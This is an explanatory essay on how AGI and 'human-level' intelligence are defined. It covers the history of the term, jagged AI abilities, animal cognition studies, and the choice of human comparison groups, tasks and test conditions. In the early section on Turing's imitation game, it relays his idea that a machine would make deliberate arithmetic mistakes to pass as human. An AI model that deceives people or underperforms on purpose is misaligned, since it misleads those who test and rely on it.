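# Artificial general intelligence and the meaning of "human-level"

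## What is AGI, and what is being asked about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. There is little agreement beyond that. METR's *AGI*, an overview from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says the common definition is a system that would match or exceed people "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks", and adds that definitions vary. OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work, and other definitions name a sum of profits or a rate of economic growth. For its own purposes, METR sets a much higher bar than the common definition: AI must be able to do nearly all non-physical work as well as experts do, even projects that take months.

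Even so, many people treat AGI as a boundary between a time when only humans have general intelligence and a time when machines have it too. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "human-level" means.

### From Turing's game to a book title

People were comparing machines with humans before the term AGI existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room sends typed questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. (Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator must tell a machine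 from a man.) Typing hides looks and voices, and the questions can cover almost any subject, from sonnets to chess. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly after five minutes. He also saw that the game might be unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. He supposed that such a machine would make deliberate mistakes in its sums. Because the game measures likeness to a person, an ability far above the human level is a handicap.

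The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 conference paper about war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud feared that self-copying molecular factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that equal or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do the work at almost any stage of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it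 broader than Gubrud's original.

Gubrud concluded that a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability. He reasoned that it would never tire, that it would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and that its makers could copy it without first giving it a twenty-year education.

The people who popularized the term did not know about his paper. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on how to build machines with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond. This had been a goal of AI since the field began, but most researchers had moved to narrower problems, and the editors wanted a name that distinguished the original goal. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this was too controversial and emailed friends for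 something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

A rival term was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used for much the same thing. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly disparaging of systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel also liked that "AGI" echoed the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests aim to measure. But as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, AI researchers went on to argue about general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists' work on it.

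The new name made it safer for researchers to say they wanted to build general intelligence. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel told Luke Muehlhauser (2013) that a first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 showed him how many AI researchers had this ambition but kept quiet about it because they feared for their reputations. Yearly conferences followed from 2008.

The book's own definition of AGI does not mention humans. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, AGI means systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation". In a piece from the year the book appeared, Goertzel (2007) placed AGI between narrow AI and a totally general AI, and objected to the phrase "human level intelligence". He still holds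 that view. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes him in September 2026 as calling the human level "an arbitrary point". The term has therefore had two meanings almost from the start, one based on comparison with the human brain and one based on adaptability. The common definition today is closer to Gubrud's.

### Generality and performance level

Musser uses the pocket calculator and the first large language models to distinguish two properties that the word "intelligence" combines. Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle, and performance level is how well it does them. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person and does almost nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but weak. They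 could attempt nearly anything a user could put into words, but they did much of it badly.

People who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they weigh the two properties differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks generality was the whole point. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Someone who requires the work to meet a professional standard will put the date later, or say that AGI hasn't arrived yet.

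Musser calls the two properties independent, which is nearly right, but researchers measure generality in terms of performance. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid of performance against generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the team's definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". A system that matches an average adult on ninety tasks out of a hundred and a leading expert on five is general by the first standard and narrow by the second, so the question "is it general?" has no answer until a threshold is specified.

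The grid sorts some cases well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that it classes the Go program AlphaGo as a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", at the 99th percentile of skilled people in one game, while the systems of around 2024 only reach "Emerging AGI". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that the grid has only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. They propose five. The objection seems fair, since most of the systems now in dispute can do more than play one game but cannot do everything.

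### Jagged profiles

A single performance level does not describe an AI system well because its abilities do not rise together. A jagged profile is a pattern of abilities far above people in some areas and far below them in others. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* mentions the familiar case of models that could answer doctoral-level science questions yet fail to count the r's in "strawberry".

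Newer systems no longer make that mistake, but their scores remain uneven. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results that OpenAI published for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026: 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 41.4 per cent on another test, AutomationBench. But tests differ in difficulty, and 41 per cent on a very hard one could still beat most people. Showing that a profile is jagged relative to people requires a human baseline, which is the measured score of a group of people on the same test under stated conditions.

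Unevenness also occurs on a much finer scale, between questions that look alike. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) uses a toy example to explain why users notice it so much. He credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In the example, a model's knowledge is a bridge on pylons, with spans that alternate between two metres and eight metres. Short spans are safe and long ones sag. The average span is five metres, but a walker spends 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users likewise meet a model's weak spots more often than a simple average suggests. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one metre and four metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80 per cent of the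 distance on the longer spans.

Gans takes this as a reason why surprising failures persist as headline scores improve. The result assumes that new knowledge fills short and long gaps in the same proportion. Training aimed at the long gaps would make the model's coverage more even, and Gans treats that as a separate way to improve a model. Small experiments also show high average quality with local failure. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), neural networks came within 0.0003 bits of ideal prediction on ordinary inputs, more than thirty times closer than the experiment required, but still failed on inputs constructed to test them.

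The phrase "human-level" fits jagged abilities poorly. Machines passed people at arithmetic generations ago and at chess in the 1990s, and they will pass them at other tasks at different times. If AGI requires human-level ability in every area, a system that has only just reached that level in its weakest area will already be far above people in most others, so it will never have been equal to a human in any ordinary sense. Gubrud seems to have expected something like this when he wrote that AI systems would probably evolve through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

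### Superintelligence and the blur

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far outdo any person, "however clever", at every intellectual activity (quoted by the blogger jefftk in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 2026). Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

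A system that matched the median adult at every mental task would be AGI under many definitions, but no one would call it superintelligent. In ordinary use, though, the distinction has mostly disappeared. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence, or something else, such as whether a machine is conscious. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions ranging from human-level intelligence to a "transhuman" form of life, with a shared intuition that AI will soon be smarter than the smartest people in the room. The term is also used for much less. The radio station KQED, in the programme note for *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), contrasts AI that finds a recipe with AGI that writes its own, which chatbots could already do years earlier. When the head of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI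 said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither defined it.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether AGI marks the point where intelligence stops being exclusively human combines at least four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

The word "stops" implies that intelligence was exclusively human to begin with. Turing saw a greater difference between living and lifeless things than between humans and other animals, and he suspected that people believe in their own superiority partly because they like to. If animals, or machines much simpler than today's, already had some kind of intelligence, then humans never had a monopoly on it for AGI to end. AGI might still end a human monopoly on something more specific, such as the ability to take on nearly any job that needs thought.

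The term "human-level" also needs a reference group of people to compare the system with, a list of tasks, and a set of conditions. For the reference group, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, while METR's working definition calls for experts. A system could match the adult sample without matching the experts.

Anyone can draw a threshold at the fiftieth percentile, but it is unclear whether anything else changes when a system crosses it. Burnell and colleagues think a system with all the cognitive capabilities of people would mark "a historic moment and a philosophical milestone". Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread the term AGI, regards the human level as one of many points in a longer progression.

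The last question is what happens to human thinking. Gubrud wrote of replacing brains. Goertzel, after using GPT-6 Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, which sounds more like an extension of his own work. A machine's ability to do a task doesn't mean people will stop doing it. Someone can consistently believe that intelligence was never exclusively human, that no sharp threshold exists, and that AI will still take over most office work.

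A forecast of when AGI will arrive can shift by years if the forecaster changes the reference group or the list of tasks, even with no new evidence about AI. If a contract or law ties a duty to AGI's arrival, parties who define AGI differently can disagree about whether the duty has begun.

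## Was intelligence exclusively human before AI?

Whether humans ever had a monopoly on intelligence depends on what the monopoly covered. It could have covered all intelligence, only general intelligence, or language and cumulative culture (knowledge that builds up over generations until it exceeds what anyone could work out alone). Or people may have been the only agents able to do science, run institutions and hold authority. Studies of animals refute the claim to all intelligence and make the claims about general intelligence and culture harder to state than one might expect.

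### Apes, toddlers and ravens

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were still far from school, so reading and arithmetic lessons could not explain their scores. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a tool that works. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze. Each subject spent three to five hours on them. The average shares of correct responses, in per cent, include these:

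| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to the right cup | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The scores can be used to compare species but not kinds of task, because guessing could earn points on 90 per cent of the physical tasks and only a third of the social ones. The chimpanzees' drop from 68 per cent on physical tasks to 36 per cent on social ones therefore doesn't mean they are half as good at social problems.

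Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills give them access to everything their group already knows. If humans simply had more all-purpose intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on both kinds of task. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the abilities that seem distinctively human. But the children also did better on causal puzzles that required a judgement before touching anything, so the team allowed that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

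*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) argues that comparisons of this sort between apes and children are unsound. The apes were in cages, were between 3 and 21 years old, and most had not spent their lives among people who point at things, unlike the uncaged two-year-olds they were compared with. Any of these differences could have produced the gap that the researchers attributed to evolution. Leavens and colleagues compare the mistake to early intelligence tests of American military recruits, in which psychologists mistook recent immigrants' unfamiliarity with English and American customs for low ability. They also cite an older study of pointing in which two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children, but the published average combined them with apes raised in institutions.

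Two apes is a small sample. Researchers have since checked some of the other objections, at least for copying actions. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, report that children tested behind bars still copied, and that apes still did not copy when the demonstrator was another ape. These findings leave open how much an ape's upbringing matters.

None of this supports the idea that only humans have intelligence. Even at face value, the scores show that chimpanzees equal toddlers at reasoning about space, quantity and cause. If Leavens and colleagues are right, apes are more intelligent than those scores suggest. Children are expected to outperform chimpanzees once they have been to school.

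Animals only distantly related to us are intelligent too. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the tests for ravens and gave them to eight birds at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age. The ravens seemed to have their full abilities by four months. Their results were very similar to those of the apes on quantities, causes and all three social scales, but not on spatial tasks. The sample was small, and the experimenters had hand-raised the birds. Some of the test labels also overstate what was measured, since, as Pika and colleagues note, following a gaze is not the same as understanding another mind. Still, the ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 300 million years ago, and ravens lack the layered cortex that mammals have. So similar abilities have probably evolved more than once, in brains that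 are organized differently.

### Was general intelligence exclusively human?

Psychologists and AI researchers mean different things by "general intelligence", and the evidence about animals depends on which meaning one uses. In psychology it usually means the g factor, a single statistical factor that accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in people's scores on mental tests. It reflects the fact that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. According to *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, several studies of other animals have found a similar factor that accounts for 30 to 60 per cent. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* gives figures of 38 to 43 per cent for mice, and lists song sparrows as an exception among the birds tested. It is not certain what these figures mean, because an animal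 that learns associations quickly might do well on every task for that reason alone.

Even if the animal results are sound, they would not show that a mouse has general intelligence in the sense that matters for AGI. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that g describes a sample of individuals and does not measure how general any one of them is. For example, a species that can do only five simple things would show a strong g factor if the individuals that are best at one of them were also best at the other four, even though every member would be narrow.

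If intelligence is measured by range of tasks, as in the debate about AGI, humans were alone before AI, because no other animal could do most of the mental work that people do. But this is partly because people chose the tasks. Johnson, writing for the University of California, gives the example of the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. Humans would look rather specialized if the tasks were based on what octopuses can do.

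A fairer question might be whether other animals can reason about new situations at all, or have only fixed responses to familiar ones. The evidence is mixed. The review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that look towards the place where a person wrongly believes an object to be, although the chimpanzees know it has gone. Scientists had thought only humans could infer what others believe in this way.

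Apes do less well at strict logic. In one test, an experimenter sets out two pairs of cups, hides food in one cup of each pair, then opens one of the four. If that cup is empty, the food must be in its partner, so the ape should stay with the same pair. If it holds food, its partner must be empty, so the ape should switch to the other pair. An ape choosing at random among the three remaining cups would switch about 66 per cent of the time. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* cites an experiment in which chimpanzees switched in 52 per cent of trials after seeing an empty cup and 85 per cent after seeing a full one. Perfect reasoners would have switched in 0 and 100 per cent. The researchers who ran that experiment concluded that chimpanzees adjust their expectations in the right direction but are never certain. The paper's own study found a weaker version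 of the same pattern in a group of great apes, at 60 and 69 per cent.

Other animals can reason flexibly to some extent, but over a much smaller range than humans. If the threshold for general intelligence is somewhere near the human range, humans were the only generally intelligent beings before AI, though a lower threshold could include some animals.

### Language and culture

Apes have culture, at least in the sense that they learn habits from one another. Researchers who study wild apes and those who study captive ones have argued for decades, but Kalan, who studies wild apes, and Tennie, who has worked mostly with captive ones, agree on this point. When neighbouring groups behave differently and neither genes nor surroundings can fully explain it, social learning is the most likely cause. Researchers have found such differences in all the great apes, and evidence of social learning in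 whales, birds, reptiles and insects.

The remaining dispute is over cumulative culture. Human techniques improve as each generation adds to them, and this seems to require learners to copy methods they could not have invented. Tennie and others have asked for evidence that apes copy such methods. In experiments, captive apes without special training generally fail to copy actions. Kalan and Tennie say that the primatologist Christophe Boesch, long a critic of such experiments, recently accepted that captive apes seem to lack some kinds of social learning. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* also finds little evidence of explicit teaching in apes, whose young mostly learn by watching tolerant adults. Together with the children's 86 per cent and the chimpanzees' 10 per cent at learning by watching, this makes a good case that only humans had cumulative culture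 on anything like the human scale.

This view faces several challenges. Trainers have taught captive apes to imitate, so apes don't wholly lack the capacity. Kalan and Tennie also cite chimpanzees that give something up to help another learn, and count this as teaching. Culture may also have made other species more intelligent. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two closely related orangutan species in zoos, where conditions were alike. The Sumatran species, which is sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean one, as one would expect if chances to learn from others favour the evolution of intelligence in general.

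Boesch's older complaint was about fairness. Scientists take it for granted that human customs are cultural, he argued, but demand proof of a particular learning mechanism before they will say the same of apes. Others complain that the requirements get stricter whenever apes meet them. The reply to Boesch was to put children through the same tests, and the children passed. As for the changing requirements, Kalan and Tennie answer that scientists ought to revise their hypotheses as evidence comes in. That seems right as far as it goes, though it would be more reassuring if the revisions sometimes went in the apes' favour. (One has: researchers used to insist on copying actions, and many now accept that copying results could be enough.)

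Many animals communicate, and chimpanzees take turns in a way that resembles conversation, but Herrmann and colleagues list language first among the skills that other primates lack.

### Anthropocentric bias

Philosophers call the unfairness that Boesch complained of "anthropocentric bias", which is the use of human standards to judge other minds without a good reason. It can mean treating a trait as necessary for intelligence just because humans have it, or holding animals or machines to a standard that people fail. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other species against an inflated picture of human performance.

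*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two forms of the bias that affect AI. One is to assume that a failed test always shows a missing ability. An animal may fail the mirror test only because it doesn't care about the mark on its face. When researchers compared people with language models on sentences containing deeply nested clauses, the people did better, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better. The first comparison had the same flaw that Leavens and colleagues see in the ape studies.

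The other form is to dismiss a successful method because it is not the human one. A program that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person does it that way, whereas one that has only memorized a huge table of sums can't, since it will fail on any sum outside the table. Millière and Rathkopf think a method should be judged by how general and flexible it is. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, because those are the ones we know, but these abilities should be a guide and not a requirement for every mind.

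The charge of bias can be overused. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues invoked it when they argued that people are "no longer alone" in general intelligence. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that we should use everything we know about where a behaviour comes from. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance, but would be foolish to trust that glance after learning that a large industry makes convincing fakes. Similarly, good answers are strong evidence of intelligence in an unaided person but weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce them.

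Maudlin is right that background knowledge is not prejudice, and Millière and Rathkopf also want researchers to look inside the machine. They disagree about what to look for. Maudlin would call a system intelligent only if it does something suitably similar to what we do. For Millière and Rathkopf, a very different process could qualify, provided it works on new problems. Their test seems better because nobody yet knows in much detail how human intelligence works, as Maudlin himself says, so it is hard to judge whether a machine's process is similar.

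### A difference in kind

Some people would reject this whole way of comparing minds. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, objects to the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing in both cases. AI researchers call a system intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it produces them. The Vatican holds that human intelligence belongs to the whole person.

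The argument draws on Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reasoning step by step from grasping a truth directly. Human intelligence includes both, and its purpose is to seek truth, ultimately in God. It also depends on having a body. People learn through illness, through reconciling with someone, even from a sunset, and no device that works only with data can match this way of learning. Only a human being can be a moral agent who chooses freely, answers to conscience and accepts the consequences. AI's advanced features therefore give it "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

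The Vatican has another reason to resist the functional view. If intelligence is what makes people valuable, and intelligence is the ability to perform tasks, then people who can perform fewer tasks would seem to be worth less. The note says that human dignity does not depend on skills and that an unconscious person has as much of it as anyone else, which one can accept without sharing the theology.

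Chen and his colleagues reply to the argument from embodiment that people would readily call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not reduce his intelligence. The Hawking example is weak because, as another commenter on Daily Nous pointed out, Hawking had a body and had lived in the world with it. The alien example is more persuasive. On moral responsibility, they answer that autonomy matters for whether a being can be held accountable, but that a system that only answers questions could still be intelligent.

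It is also hard to use embodiment to distinguish humans in particular, because chimpanzees and ravens have bodies, grow up among others and learn from what happens to them. If that is what AI lacks, it separates machines from animals in general, including humans. In the Vatican's account, humans must therefore be set apart by abstract thought, openness to truth and conscience. A test could provide evidence about abstract thought, but it is hard to see what result could show that a system was, or was not, open to truth in the required sense. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Nonverbal Rationality?* that philosophers who tie rationality to language or reflection struggle to account for infants who barely speak.

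The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. The Vatican describes AGI as a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It doesn't argue that such a system is impossible, but it denies that performing those tasks would amount to human intelligence. Someone could accept this and still expect AI to do nearly all the work people now do by thinking.

### What people say when machines improve

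People's ideas about what is special to humans also shift as AI advances. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that when people discussed the victories of the Go program AlphaGo, they often turned to what AI could not yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the two researchers listed twenty human attributes. AI shares ten of these, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw the division in much the same way.

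About 800 people then read an article, half of them about an AI revolution and half about the remarkable qualities of trees. When they later rated how essential each attribute is to being human, those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In a later experiment, merely mentioning AI's progress produced the effect. Including the follow-up experiments, the research involved more than 5,000 people.

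Santoro and Monin had also expected people who read about advances in AI to see the attributes it shares with humans, such as logic, as less important to being human. This did not happen, although participants did put more weight on the attributes AI lacks. The experiments therefore support only a mild version of the familiar accusation that people redefine humanity each time a machine catches up.

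The findings may already be out of date. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that they collected the data in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) later found that the models do not change people's ideas of what is uniquely human in a single direction. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, AI with social and emotional skills can lead people to see other humans as less human, while AI whose abilities are plainly unlike ours has the opposite effect.

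Such experiments measure attitudes, and a defensive attitude can still be correct. Love may well be more essential to being human than arithmetic. But the results are a reason for caution when someone claims, just after a machine has learned to do something, that real intelligence was always something else.

### What AI could end

Intelligence was not exclusively human before AI, because ravens and chimpanzees are intelligent too. If general intelligence means handling most of the tasks people handle, AI could end the human monopoly on it, and Chen and his colleagues think it already has.

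People are no longer the only ones who can hold a conversation, although the Vatican would deny that a machine understands what it says. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, human children first stood out for their skill at absorbing what others already knew. Language models get most of their abilities from the written record of human culture, so in this one respect they resemble a child more than a chimpanzee does, although they learn without a childhood or a teacher who points at things. For now, their knowledge can still be described as inherited from people, which fits the Vatican's description of AI as a product of human intelligence. That description will fit less well as people and machines build on results that AI systems found.

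Before AI, humans' monopoly on science, institutions and authority was their most secure. No animal or lone human had come close to any of them, because all three depend on accumulated culture. Science and administration are largely mental work, so a system that met the common definition of AGI could do much of both, but authority isn't a skill. A machine could do everything a judge does, but it wouldn't be a judge until people made it one, and whether they should is a separate question from whether it is intelligent.

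## Human-level compared with whom, at which tasks and under what conditions?

A claim that an AI system is "human-level" is incomplete unless it specifies which people the system has to match, which tasks count, what conditions both sides work under (time, tools, cost and training), how reliable the system must be, and how to combine the results into one verdict. The combining rule could be an average, the share of tasks passed, or the worst single result.

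*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" cannot define AGI and calls it a "sociological comparison", because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to add up their abilities. Majumdar wants every claim about AGI to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and limits on computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. Without these, Majumdar argues, the claim is undefined and so cannot even be false. Majumdar is right about the missing details, but they don't make the comparison useless. Doctors find height charts helpful even though "tall" also means nothing without a reference group.

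### A world with ten fields

Suppose there are ten fields of mental work, each with its own specialists. Everyone scores 90 in their own speciality and 50 in each of the other nine fields, for an average of (90 + 9 × 50) / 10 = 54. An AI system scores 80 in every field. Its average is 26 points higher than any person's, but the specialists in each field beat it by ten points. The system is far above human level when compared with individuals across all ten fields, but below it in every field when compared with that field's specialists. More testing would not settle whether the system is human-level, because all the scores are already known.

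A system's percentile also depends on the group it is compared with. If nine out of ten people score 50 in any given field and the rest are specialists who score higher, a system that scores between the two groups outperforms 90 per cent of the population but ranks last among the specialists.

The right comparison depends on what the system is for. Suppose a fraction *w* of a job falls within one speciality and the rest is spread over other fields. A specialist working alone would score 90*w* + 50(1 − *w*), which exceeds the system's 80 only when *w* is above 0.75. The system therefore beats any single person at a job that is less than three-quarters specialised. It doesn't beat a team of ten specialists who each handle their own field, because they would score 90 on everything. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026)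 require a superintelligence to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts.

A system that scored 90 in every field would only equal the specialists, but no one person in this world comes close to that. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. A blog post, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, objects that people describe AGI as a human-level milestone and then call it distant because current models miss a standard that almost no human meets. That is a fair complaint about the label, but an employer who can hire a specialist still has good reason to compare the system's score with the specialist's.

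### Which people

Companies rarely say which humans they mean. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compare definitions from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. They note that each could refer to the best person at a given task, a person picked at random, or an average of all humanity, and that some discussions seem to refer to many people working together.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grid, introduced in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), is more exact. A system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" if it reaches at least the 90th, "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") if it reaches at least the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people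 who are literate and fluent in English.

Morris and colleagues don't say how much skill a person needs to count as skilled. In the ten-field world, the system that scores 80 is "Expert" in all ten fields if everyone counts because they know the basics, but it isn't even "Competent" if only specialists count. Morris and colleagues seem to use both standards. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which compares it with the public rather than illustrators.

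Other Google DeepMind papers use different comparison groups. Burnell and colleagues call for the representative sample of educated adults described earlier. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at roughly the median performance of today's humans. They equate this with "Competent AGI", although Morris and colleagues defined that level by the median of skilled adults. In the ten-field world, the median for all humans is 50, while the median for skilled adults could be 90. Shane Legg co-authored all three papers, so even close collaborators can mean different things by "median human".

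### Which tasks

Many definitions of AGI refer to any intellectual task that a human can do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that the list of such tasks is endless, that nobody has said what "comparable to a competent human" means across different tasks, and that a very large bundle of narrow programs could come close to qualifying. Morris and colleagues also think a complete list is impossible. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, including some that test whether a system can learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help.

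Most definitions leave out physical work. Morris and colleagues say that physical abilities make a system more general but should not be a requirement, partly because robotics has lagged behind other kinds of AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition that excludes movement isn't really general. Excluding physical work seems reasonable when judging whether a machine has general intelligence, since a paralysed person is no less intelligent for being unable to walk. But it is a problem when estimating how much of the economy AI could take over, because it leaves out construction, nursing, cooking and many other kinds of work.

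The tasks also need weights. Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it after seeing its work, without knowing it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI (AI defined by the size of its effects on society) has arrived when agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Under that rule, one highly paid lawyer counts for as much as several cleaners. If jobs were weighted by hours of work instead, AI that did well at law and badly at cleaning would score lower.

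Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change to the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI if the change brings in tasks on which its performance collapses. How worrying this is depends on how scores are combined. If scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged, shifting 1 per cent of the weight to tasks the system fails completely lowers its score by at most one point, so only a system very near the pass mark is at risk. If the overall score is the system's lowest score on any task, a single new task can disqualify it.

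### Under what conditions

A recent experiment at the California Institute of Technology shows how much test conditions can change a comparison between AI and people. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 960 questions about images from ten existing tests, such as which of two captions fits a picture. In the main study, 120 people each answered some of the questions under four sets of conditions, and 20 AI models answered the same questions. The image stayed on screen either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as the participant liked. The question appeared either before or after the image. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

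| Viewing time | Question shown | Human accuracy online (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9 |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7 |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8 |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0 |

Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who glimpsed the image before seeing the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. Seven models were therefore above human level under the first conditions and below it under the second. Kang and colleagues recommend the second conditions as the standard because they most resemble how researchers test models, but warn against treating people's results under them as the limit of human ability. Participants could not zoom in, and most of the questions on which they did worse than the stronger models came from three tests, at least some of which ask about small details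 in large images.

Tools raise a harder problem, because a person with a calculator, a search engine or an AI assistant can do more than a person without one. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in the comparison should have such tools and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For instance, comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety equipment is a poor way to judge whether the car is safe enough, because real drivers now have some.

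Genewein and colleagues point out that people who may use any tool could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. They therefore define superintelligence by comparison with imagined experts who have ten years and only the technology of 2010. They also consider a much stricter standard, under which a system would be superintelligent only if adding a large group of humans to it made practically no difference. A chess program far better than any human player could still fail a test like this if a player occasionally improved its moves.

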